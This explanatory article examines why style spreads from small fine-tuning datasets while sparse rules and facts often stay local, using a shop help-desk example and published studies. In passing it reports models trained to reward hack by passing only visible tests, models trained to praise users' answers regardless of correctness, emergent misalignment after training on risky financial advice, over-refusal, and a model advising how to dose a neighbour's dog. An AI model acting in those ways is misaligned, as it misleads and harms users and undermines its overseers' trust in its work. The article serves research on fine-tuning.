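# Which behaviours transfer from small fine-tuning datasets and which remain local

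## What does it mean for a trained behaviour to transfer or to stay local?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first produce a pretrained model by adjusting the program's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering customers in a company's own voice.

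A fine-tuned model handles every request, including requests that look nothing like its training examples. A trained behaviour transfers if it appears in contexts absent from the training data, and is local if it appears only in contexts like those in the training data. One behaviour can transfer while another from the same dataset stays local, and a trainer who checks only how well the model reproduces its examples will not notice.

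### Pretrained models, chat models and fine-tuning

A chat model is a pretrained model that has been trained further to reply as an assistant. Before this further training, a model is not very useful to talk to. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, Lambert (2025) prompted the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

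A chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, with special markers separating the system, user and assistant roles. The system prompt comes first. The developer who deploys the model writes it, and the user normally does not see it. It can contain anything from today's date to instructions about how the model should talk. The example in the RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* is a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate.

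Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further on example prompts and replies, raising the probability of each token in the replies. It uses the same objective as pretraining, except that trainers usually leave out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write replies rather than prompts. A dataset of replies from a person or another model, which the trained model is meant to reproduce, is called an imitation dataset. SFT sets a target only for what follows the training prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that ordinary fine-tuning under one system prompt places no constraint on the model's behaviour under any other, so any change there is a side effect, whether or not it is wanted.

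Many people fine-tune models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA at rank 32 trains one matrix of 4,096 by 32 and one of 32 by 4,096, or about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million (1.6%). Training needs far fewer computing resources as a result, but the addition is active in every conversation, so LoRA does not by itself keep a behaviour local.

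According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, fine-tuning means the developer no longer has to put examples into every request, and a smaller, cheaper model can do well at one task. Good examples are expensive to write, which is a reason to keep the dataset small. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples, reports improvements from 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* recommends starting with 100 and going up to thousands if needed, while its *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and according to its *Deprecations* page, even active customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs on January 6, 2027. Research on the subject mostly uses models with public weights and datasets somewhat larger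 than the vendors' minimum. Here, "small" means tens to a few thousand examples.

The examples in a small dataset also tend to have similar contexts. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends repeating the best available instructions in every training example, especially when there are fewer than 100. The model is then trained on the new behaviour in only one training context, meaning the system prompt, subject and form of request that surround it.

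### A help desk with 500 replies

Suppose an online shop fine-tunes a chat model on 500 replies by its best help-desk agent. Every reply is warm and brief, at 200 tokens. Five of them respond to a question about medicines by referring the customer to a pharmacist instead of giving advice.

Warmth here is a pervasive style, meaning that it appears in nearly every training reply. The referral is a sparse rule, which applies only under some condition and so appears in few replies. The five medicine replies contain 1,000 of the dataset's 100,000 tokens, and only some of those tokens make the referral, so it contributes much less to the training loss than warmth does.

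Warmth also differs from the referral in having no condition attached, so the model can reproduce it without working out when it applies. For the referral, the model has to infer the condition from five examples, which are consistent with many rules. If the five customers asked about painkillers and cough syrup, the agent's replies fit the rule "refer questions about medicines", but they fit "refer any question about health", "refer anyone who mentions feeling ill" and even "refer messages that contain the word *dose*" equally well. The data don't show which of these rules the shop intends.

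Each behaviour can end up in several ways:

| Outcome | Warm, brief style | Referral to a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over as wanted | Replies about products launched after training are warm and short | A question about a medicine that no training prompt named gets a referral |
| Spreads where unwanted | A customer who needs twelve assembly steps gets three cheerful lines | Questions about shampoo or a broken thermometer get a referral |
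| Stays with near-copies of the training prompts | The tone appears only under the help-desk system prompt | Only questions worded like the five originals get a referral |
| Not learned | Replies read as they did before training | The model advises on the dose itself |

A behaviour can also transfer in some cases and stay local in others. A model might refer shampoo questions to the pharmacist but still advise a parent on a child's dose because the question came in the middle of a long story.

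Vendors warn of both over-application and locality. OpenAI warns that a model will probably refuse too often if 60% of its training replies say "I cannot answer this" but only 5% of its replies in use should. Google Cloud warns that if every training prompt has fields marked "question:" and "context:", the model will not recognise the pattern in live prompts that leave out the context, even if the question appeared word for word in the training set. Neither company gives measurements, so these warnings are better read as practitioners' experience than as findings.

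Whether a behaviour should transfer or stay local depends on what the trainer wants. The shop wants the referral to reach every medicine it sells, but it may want a jokey tone to stay with one brand's system prompt. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) notes that several projects train behaviours that are meant to generalise beyond their examples, and that narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far more broadly than expected. Zhao and colleagues list cases where transfer would be a failure, such as a capability locked behind a password, or a hidden response to a key phrase that lets an owner prove a model is theirs. A trainer therefore has to write down how far a behaviour should spread before judging whether a measurement is good or bad.

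### How researchers measure transfer

To test whether a behaviour transfers, the researcher fine-tunes the model, writes test prompts that differ from the training prompts in some chosen respect, samples replies, and counts how many show the behaviour. Choosing that difference takes the most judgement. For the pharmacist rule, the researcher could hold out wordings (an old question retold as an anecdote), prompts (new questions about the same medicines), subjects (medicines for pets) or the system prompt. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A conditional rule also needs prompts on which the behaviour would be wrong, such as the shampoo question, because a model that refers everybody to a pharmacist would pass every test about medicines.

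In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models to give unsafe advice on medicine or on extreme sports, then also tested them on cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself and social questions, which were held out of training. Zhao and colleagues instead kept the test questions the same and changed the system prompt.

A fixed test can measure some behaviours. Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins, which a program can detect by searching for the word. They also trained models to reward hack, which means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. They counted code as a hack if it passed the tests visible in the prompt but failed others that the model had not seen. A fixed test takes few resources to run and gives the same result every time, but it can be crude. For example, a search for "pharmacist" meant to find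 replies that recommend asking one would also count "there is no need to ask a pharmacist".

Nobody can write such a test for warmth, so researchers use a second language model as judge. Mukherjee and colleagues gave each reply to a judge model with a page of criteria and had it return one of three labels: unsafe, safe or degenerate, the last for gibberish and severe repetition. They threw out any evaluation in which a quarter or more of the replies were degenerate. The third label matters because heavy fine-tuning can break a model, which then gives little unsafe advice only because it gives little advice of any kind. They also checked the unsafe-advice results with another judge, built on GPT-4o.

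Such counts are less precise when there are fewer test prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues had 396 test prompts on do-it-yourself but only 85 on social questions. With one reply per prompt, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the larger set and about 6 on the smaller (by the usual 95% approximation), so a small amount of transfer is hard to tell from none.

### Narrowness

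Zhao and colleagues reduce the comparison between system prompts to one number, which they use to compare 120 fine-tuned models. Write B(s) for the rate at which the trained model shows the behaviour under system prompt s. Let t be the training prompt and s₁ to sₙ the other prompts in the test, leaving out any that explicitly ask for the behaviour. Then

narrowness = B(t) − [B(s₁) + … + B(sₙ)] / n

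Suppose the shop's model refers 60% of medicine questions to a pharmacist under the help-desk prompt. Under four other prompts it does so for 30%, 5%, 5% and 0%, which averages 10%. The narrowness is the difference between 60% and this average, or 50 percentage points. A large positive value means the behaviour occurs much more often under its training prompt than under the others.

A small narrowness value is harder to interpret. Rates of 60% everywhere give a narrowness of zero, but so do rates of 0% everywhere, where the model has learned nothing. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a low value as a sign of broad transfer only when the behaviour remains strong under both the training prompt and the others. A high value is also ambiguous. Rates of 95% under the training prompt and 45% elsewhere give 50 points, as do rates of 50% and 0%, but the behaviour has spread to almost half of all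 replies elsewhere in the first case and to none in the second. The two rates should always accompany the difference.

The average is easier to interpret alongside the spread across prompts and the rate before fine-tuning. The 30% in the example may come from a prompt that closely resembles the help-desk prompt. Many chat models already send some medicine questions to a pharmacist, and if this model did so 8% of the time before fine-tuning, most of the 10% is not transfer. Narrowness measures only dependence on the system prompt, so a behaviour with a narrowness of zero could still depend entirely on the subject or wording of the question.

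### What a good score can hide

Developers usually test a fine-tuned model on a random part of the dataset kept back from training, and OpenAI recommends a test set with roughly the same diversity of inputs and replies as the training data. This catches a model that has memorised its examples, but it is a poor test of transfer because the kept-back examples share the training context. It may also miss a rule that appears in only a few examples. If the shop keeps back 50 of its 500 replies at random, there is about a 59% chance that none of the five medicine replies is among them, and the model could then score perfectly without being tested on medicines.

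*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can look successful when it is tested only on problems close to the training data. The paper compares models on problems at graded distances from those they trained on. After SFT on reference solutions, the normalised gain was 21.9% at the nearest level of transfer, 3.0% on problems retold with a different story, and near zero or negative at the far levels.

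Sometimes examples held out from the training data cannot show which behaviour a model has learned. In one dataset that Zhao and colleagues used, a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the assistant confirms it with praise. The user is right in all 1,000 examples, so a model that had learned to praise correct answers and one that had learned to praise any answer would respond the same way to held-out examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested with wrong answers, which is the only way to tell the two apart.

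A judge model can mistake a change in style for a change in values. Mukherjee and colleagues had their medical judge mark a reply as unsafe if it omitted necessary caution for, say, infants or pregnant women. That is sensible for medical advice, but brief replies leave things out. If a researcher scored the help-desk model by these criteria, its unsafe rate might rise because its replies had become shorter. A second judge with similar criteria would probably make the same mistake. To measure how much of the rise comes from style alone, the researcher could compare replies of similar length, or ask the model before fine-tuning to be equally brief and score those replies too.

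## How does the next-token objective treat a pervasive style and a sparse rule?

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the next-token loss, averaged over every token in the training replies. This loss has no separate term for tone or for a rule about medicines. A pervasive style still gets most of the training, because it accounts for far more of the tokens that the model would otherwise get wrong. If the examples never show where a behaviour should stop, a low loss is no evidence that the model will stop there, however many tokens the behaviour covers.

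### The loss and its gradient

Take a prompt x and a training reply made of tokens y₁ to y_T. At each position the model receives the prompt and the earlier tokens of the reply, and computes a probability p for the correct next token. The loss is

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A correct token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 nats to the sum, one with probability 0.3 adds 1.20, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61.

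To see what training does with this number, go back one step in the computation. The model first gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z_v, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The loss at a single position is log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y, where z_j is the model's score for token j and y is the correct token. Its derivative with respect to the score z_v is p_v − 1 if v is the correct token and p_v otherwise, where p_v is the predicted probability of v. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the vector of these derivatives the prediction gap and treats it as the force behind each update.

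Suppose a customer asks the help desk how much cough syrup to take, and the training reply begins "Please ask your pharmacist". After "Please", the model might give "take" a probability of 0.90, "ask" 0.01 and all other tokens together 0.09. The gradient with respect to the tokens' scores is −0.99 for "ask", +0.90 for "take" and +0.09 spread over the rest. Gradient descent changes the weights in the opposite direction, so the score of "ask" rises and the score of "take" falls. If the model had already given "ask" a probability of 0.90, its gradient would have been −0.10, about a tenth as large. A training token therefore has a larger effect when the model gives it a low probability, and almost no effect when the model already predicts it with near certainty.

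### 10,000 style tokens and five referrals

The shop's dataset has 500 replies of 200 tokens each. Suppose that 20 tokens in each reply carry the warm tone, 10,000 in total, and that the model gives each of them a probability of 0.3 before training. Suppose also that each of the five referrals has one decisive token with a probability of 0.01, such as "ask" in place of "take", and nine more with a probability of 0.5, because "your pharmacist" is easy to predict after "ask". These probabilities are unmeasured assumptions, chosen for illustration.

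| Tokens | Number | Assumed probability | Loss per token (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Total pull on the correct tokens' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm style | 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 12,040 | 7,000 |
| Decisive referral tokens | 5 | 0.01 | 4.605 | 23 | 5 |
| Other referral tokens | 45 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 31 | 22.5 |

The style tokens account for about 12,040 nats of loss and the referrals for about 54, a ratio near 222 to 1. If the model learned the five referrals perfectly and nothing else changed, the average loss over the 100,000 tokens would fall by roughly 0.0005 nats, too little for a developer to tell from the training curve whether the model had learned the rule.

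The ratio is sensitive to the assumptions. A chat model that is already friendly might start by giving the style tokens a probability of 0.8, and they would then account for 2,231 nats of loss, 41 times as much as the referrals. The ratio also shrinks during training. When the style tokens reach 0.9, they account for about 1,054 nats, so the ratio would fall to 19 even if the loss on the referrals had not changed. The calculation therefore predicts that the model will learn the tone before the rule, not that it will never learn the rule.

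Shares of the loss are also only a rough guide to how the weights change. Gradients from different examples add up when they require the same change to the weights and partly cancel when they conflict. For instance, a reply that begins "Glad to help" and one that begins "Happy to help" favour different first words, though both favour a friendly opening.

### What the model can memorise

The decisive token in a referral has a pull of 0.99, compared with 0.7 for a style token. There are only five of these decisive tokens, but a trainer usually runs through a small dataset several times, and the gradient on them stays large until the model predicts them. With enough passes, the model will produce all five referrals when given the original questions. The loss on those replies will then be close to zero, whatever the model uses to recognise the questions.

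How far the referral reaches beyond them depends on how a training step on one prompt changes the predictions on another. Ren splits this effect into three factors. For one small step of size η on the example (x, y), the change at a different prompt x′ is approximately

Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the prediction gap at the training example. K measures how strongly the weights that determine the scores at x also determine the scores at x′. A accounts for probabilities having to sum to one, so that if one token gains, others lose. A large prediction gap at one prompt has no effect at another if K is near zero, but can have a large effect if K is large.

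*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the shop example, this would be a referral in reply to a question about shampoo. Whether the shampoo question gets a referral depends on its K with the five medicine questions. K reflects the model's internal computation, which may not match a person's idea of which questions are alike. The formula is exact only for very small steps, K changes during training, and the formula covers one token while a reply has many. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* handles the multiple tokens by analysing only the first token of the reply.

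None of this matters much for the warm tone, because all 500 replies start at the same kind of position, just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and each trains the model towards a friendly opening.

### When every example meets the condition

Adding more medicine questions would help with the problem so far, which is that there are too few of them, but more data of the same kind cannot help with the next problem.

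Suppose every training prompt meets some condition c. A model that does X only when c holds, and otherwise behaves as it did before fine-tuning, has the same training loss as a model that always does X. The loss is a sum over training prompts, and on each of these the two models give the same replies with the same probabilities. They differ only on prompts where c fails, and the training set contains none of these, however large it is.

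In the shop's dataset, all 500 replies come after the help-desk system prompt. "Be warm under this system prompt" and "be warm" fit these replies equally well, so the model can learn the one the trainer didn't want even when the loss goes down.

The data constrain the referral rule better, because 495 replies show the agent not referring anyone. If a model that always referred gave the correct token a probability of 0.01 at just one position in each of those replies, it would incur 2,280 nats of extra loss, over 40 times what the five referrals contribute. The data therefore rule out "always refer", but they don't separate "refer questions about medicines" from "refer questions about health" unless they include replies where the agent answered a health question that wasn't about medicines. A few such replies are more useful than another hundred about delivery times, where the two rules agree.

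These contrasting replies mainly keep referrals from spreading beyond the medicine questions. The model already answers a question about a broken thermometer directly before training, so the prediction gap is small and the example has little effect at first. Its effect grows only once training on the medicine questions has made a referral more likely for the thermometer question too.

When the loss is equal for two rules, the outcome depends on the pretrained model and on which solution gradient descent reaches first. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of what that solution looks like inside the model. The researchers used LoRA on a single layer of the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B to train it to choose the risky option in made-up scenarios, or in other runs the safe one. They then examined what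 the LoRA matrices added to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay almost entirely along one direction in both texts. The researchers also replaced the LoRA matrices with a single trained vector added to the activations, and it worked as well or better.

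A model that adds the same thing to a text about a naval battle as to a question about risk is mechanically following something close to the rule "always do X". This is a simple change that lowers the loss on every example, and nothing in a uniform dataset penalises it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* by measuring the loss. They fine-tuned models on documents that all concerned one set of invented facts, for instance about baking cakes. Using unrelated web text, they computed the average difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, then removed that difference while the fine-tuned model processed text. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tested, so the constant addition had been useful there. On general web text, the loss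 fell in two of them, a Qwen and a Llama model, so the addition had been raising it. In the third, a Gemma model, the effect on web text was no larger than that of removing unrelated directions. Each training set had 40,000 documents, far more than a small dataset, but the explanation depends on its uniformity.

A constant addition can produce a conditional behaviour. In another task, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger was present in the system prompt and to play safe otherwise. With a single vector added at the last token, whether or not the trigger was there, the model responded correctly to nearly every new example. They tentatively explain this through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens into the current one. The vector seems to change what the last token draws in, which can include the trigger only when it is present.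 When they restored the original model's attention queries at that token, the trigger stopped working.

So even a very simple change to the weights can produce a conditional behaviour. The trigger task differed from the risk task in having examples on both sides of the condition. Several experiments, described in the section on conditional rules, test this by putting a flag in some training prompts.

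### Which tokens fine-tuning changes

The help-desk calculation uses assumed probabilities, but *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared real models before and after chat training. The chat model Llama-2-7b-chat answered 1,000 requests, and the study checked how the pretrained Llama-2-7b ranked the token the chat model had chosen at each position. The pretrained model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Where the two models disagreed strongly, the tokens mostly shaped the reply's manner: "Thank", "However", "Remember", the numbers that start a list, and the words of apologies and refusals. For words that carried knowledge, such as the name of a dog breed, the pretrained model would mostly have made the same choice. The disagreement was largest near the start of a reply and then faded. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter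 models gave similar results.

Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that such training mainly teaches a style. But at every position, their method gives the pretrained model the chat model's own words up to that point, which makes it easier for the two models to agree. After "Thank you for asking! The", a pretrained model would probably continue politely even without chat training. Changing a small share of tokens can also greatly change what a reply does. In a 200-token reply, replacing "take" with "ask" changes only one token, but it determines whether the customer gets a dose. The method would count that reply as nearly unchanged, even if the model had learned to refer the customer perfectly.

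Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, separated style from subject and fact more directly. They had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts of biomedical papers, changing only the style to casual speech in one version, only the subject in another (to finance, for example), and only the facts, to false ones, in a third. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million abstracts and tracked the difference in loss between the originals and the rewrites, which shows how strongly a model favours one over the other.

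A growing preference for biomedical subjects and academic prose caused most of the improvement on biomedical text and most of the loss of performance on ordinary web text. Learning facts accounted for only a small part of either change, and it progressed slowly but steadily. Styles further from the training data had larger drops in probability, so the drop was larger for rap lyrics than for casual prose. The preferences for subject and style changed almost independently of each other.

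The preferences were strongest in the first ten tokens of a document, where 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts were enough to establish them. One would expect this from the gradient. At the start of a text, nothing yet indicates whether it will be an abstract or a song, so a general model spreads its probability widely and assigns little to the correct tokens. A hundred tokens in, the style is obvious from the preceding text, and the next academic phrase is no longer improbable. Zhang and Wu found weaker preferences at those later positions, though the preferences kept growing with more data.

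LoRA adapters that trained as little as a few hundredths of a percent of the parameters learned subject and style about as well as full fine-tuning did, but they learned facts less well. A higher learning rate strengthened the preference for subject and style but did not change the results for facts.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to small imitation datasets because it used continuous documents instead of replies and, at the large end, 2,000 times as many documents as the shop has replies. Zhang and Wu also acknowledge that technical terms belong to both style and content, so their separation of the two is only approximate. They found that mixing in a little general text reduced the learned preferences only modestly, whereas Minder and colleagues later found that adding one general document for every ten training documents substantially weakened the constant addition to the activations.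 The two papers measured different things, and a model can lose this readable trace on unrelated text while still preferring the trained style. It is therefore safer for a trainer to check the likelihood of the text or, better still, actual replies.

### Is alignment tuning superficial?

These measurements bear on a longer dispute about what chat training adds to a pretrained model. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and got a capable assistant. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use when responding to users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If this is right, a small dataset should change little besides the model's manner.

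In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on up to 10,000 examples and classified the models' mistakes. For school mathematics, the training replies broke each problem into smaller questions, and the models had to use the same format. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling with more data. Overall accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples, with no sign of levelling off early.

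They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA and one on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA model got 14.7% of a standard set of school problems right, and the mathematics model got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the LIMA model's replies on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics model's on 0.24%. A developer relying on such a judge would have picked the less accurate model because of its style.

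In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a chat model's improvement over its pretrained version a deliberately shallow change could reproduce. They froze everything in a pretrained Llama 2 model except its output layer, which turns the final activations into scores for tokens, and trained that layer to match the predictions of the corresponding chat model. The altered layer can favour "To find" over a heading, but it can't change how the model combines information from different parts of the text. It recovered all of the chat model's advantage in avoiding harmful and toxic replies, and on average 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. In one example, the model set out the right steps for calculating the price of some pastries but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

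The missing 42% may say more about output layers than about how deep the change is, however. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute has gone on because nobody defined "knowledge" or "superficial". They replace both with a length. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with access to the model:

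C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The hypothesis then becomes that a pretrained model makes a short program sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. The program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or the weights of an adapter. On the same kind of school mathematics, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help, and a program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph of text, brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, small training sets at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. Training only the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

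These lengths are closely related to the next-token loss. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in a training set by compressing it with the model's own predictions, and the compressed size is roughly the total loss converted to bits. By that measure, the shop's five referrals, with a total loss of 54 nats, take 78 bits, while its style tokens take about 17,400. But those 78 bits encode five instances of the rule and don't specify which questions it covers.

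Under the new definition, a task may take little information to do well and a great deal to do as well as possible, which answers Raghavendra and colleagues' objection. This seems right, but it weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a limit on how long a program can be and still count as superficial, because they see no principled one. Without a limit, it is hard to imagine a result that would refute the claim. Their measured lengths are also only upper bounds, since nobody can prove that a program is the shortest.

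A small change to the weights can alter more than style. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible kind, recovered 73% to 90% of full fine-tuning's performance on reasoning tests with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters. The study covers one model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, and mostly mathematics. Together with the 545-byte program, it suggests that behaviour is easy to change when pretraining has already prepared it, which includes style and a good deal of skill. The same does not apply to facts the model has never seen.

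The old hypothesis is a fair guide to the tone and layout of the shop's replies, which a hundred examples may well settle, but not to the referral rule. "Refer questions about medicines" and "refer questions about health" are both short instructions that a capable model can easily learn, so ease of learning does not favour one over the other.

### Changes in values

Token counts can sometimes explain what looks like a change in a model's values. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on LIMA, its score for harmful replies rose from 3.84 to 4.63, on a scale where the official chat model scored 1.00. Perhaps the model learned to give the full, orderly answers of a good assistant and did the same for harmful requests, which would explain the rise without any change in what it favours.

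Other cases are harder to explain this way. Minder and colleagues examined some models that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. These models also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, which is an example of emergent misalignment. Counting tokens suggests that such a model will talk about investments and perhaps sound pushy, but gives no reason to expect harmful answers about anything else. The argument from missing conditions explains a little more, because "give reckless advice about money" and "give reckless advice" have the same loss on a dataset that is all about money. But that makes it equally consistent with a narrow change and a broad one, so it doesn't predict which will occur.

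Another model in the same collection was fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, yet it came to favour cats. Minder and colleagues recovered words such as "cat" and "kitty" from the change in its activations on unrelated text. No token in its training data is about cats, so splitting the total loss into a style part and a rule part leaves no term for this preference.

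## Why does style carry over from a few hundred examples when knowledge often does not?

A pretrained model can usually write in the style of a small dataset before fine-tuning, and nearly every training reply pushes it towards that style. Facts are harder to teach because each one appears in only a few replies, may be new to the model, and comes up in users' questions in forms that the training text doesn't contain. The difference is one of degree. A model can learn a handful of new facts well from the right examples, and a newly learned style can lower its scores in subjects that the training data didn't cover.

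### A thousand replies in one manner

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the dataset for *LIMA* so that the prompts varied widely while the replies shared the style of an assistant. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from Reddit and 50 items from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 replies themselves in a uniform tone. To keep the style consistent, they discarded Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and changed wikiHow's usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer".

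Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model LLaMa 65B on these examples, about 750,000 tokens, to produce LIMA. Crowd workers then compared its replies with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. They also preferred it more often than not to Alpaca 65B, the same pretrained model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The style carried over to tasks with no counterpart in the training data, such as writing a stand-up routine. Zhou and colleagues rated 45% of 20 replies to such prompts excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in a random sample of 50 replies. These samples are small, but they show no sharp drop in quality.

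A few extra examples could greatly change the form of the replies. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no multi-turn conversations, and in live conversations the model failed to do what the user asked in 15 of 42 turns. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained again, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. In another test, as few as six examples determined whether the model could write text with a complex structure. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so Zhou and colleagues are probably right that the model had learned the ability in pretraining and the examples only brought it out.

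Refusals were less reliable. Only 13 of the 1,000 training replies fully or partly refused a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It declined to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

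Zhou and colleagues also varied the data for a smaller model, LLaMa 7B. Training it on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its replies, which ChatGPT rated for helpfulness. Varied prompts did help. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples gave better results than training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. More data should make little difference if the examples mainly teach a manner that the model has already picked up.

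Ratings of helpfulness are a poor measure of whether a reply is true. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o compare mathematics answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the less accurate ones. The LIMA results are good evidence that 1,000 examples can teach a model to write in the style of an assistant, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds almost no knowledge, because the study did not measure knowledge before and after training.

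### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured style and accuracy separately in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to reproduce ChatGPT's replies in conversations that people had shared online. Crowd workers compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, and rated about 70% of the best model's replies as equal or better.

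The imitators did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about subjects covered by Wikipedia. ChatGPT itself scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on a narrower dataset for this test, made up of 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated from ten real ones.

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
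| Short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation made the models sound more like ChatGPT, but their scores moved further from ChatGPT's. In one example, a user asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. The imitator's answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but all of its content was wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the pretrained model. They argue that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to bring out what it already knows, and that training on replies containing facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. Suppose a smaller model is trained on a ChatGPT reply that names the inventor of some device, and it has never encountered the name. The gradient raises the probability of that name in that reply, but the pattern shared across thousands of such replies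 is that a confident name comes next. The model can learn that pattern without learning who invented anything. Using a larger pretrained model improved accuracy much more than adding imitation data did.

The scores in the table reflect answer style as well as knowledge. Natural Questions is usually scored by exact match, so a chatty answer may be marked wrong even if it contains the right fact. The narrow dataset had answers of only a few words, which would help a model answer in the form the test expects. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data conflict with the format of such tests. Style may therefore explain some of the fall from 17 to 10 and some of the rise to 22.

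These datasets were also larger than the help desk's, ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, while its 500 replies contain 100,000. That makes the result more discouraging for a shop that hopes its model will learn an expert's knowledge along with her tone, since even 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversation did not give the imitators ChatGPT's knowledge.

### A conversational tone from 100 examples

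Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, tested whether 100 examples are enough to teach Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters, to answer the way people talk. Another model wrote questions and answers from random Wikipedia passages, then simplified each answer until it scored at least 75 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which gives higher scores to text with shorter words and sentences. Marquardt and Brule counted a reply as conversational if it scored 60 or more.

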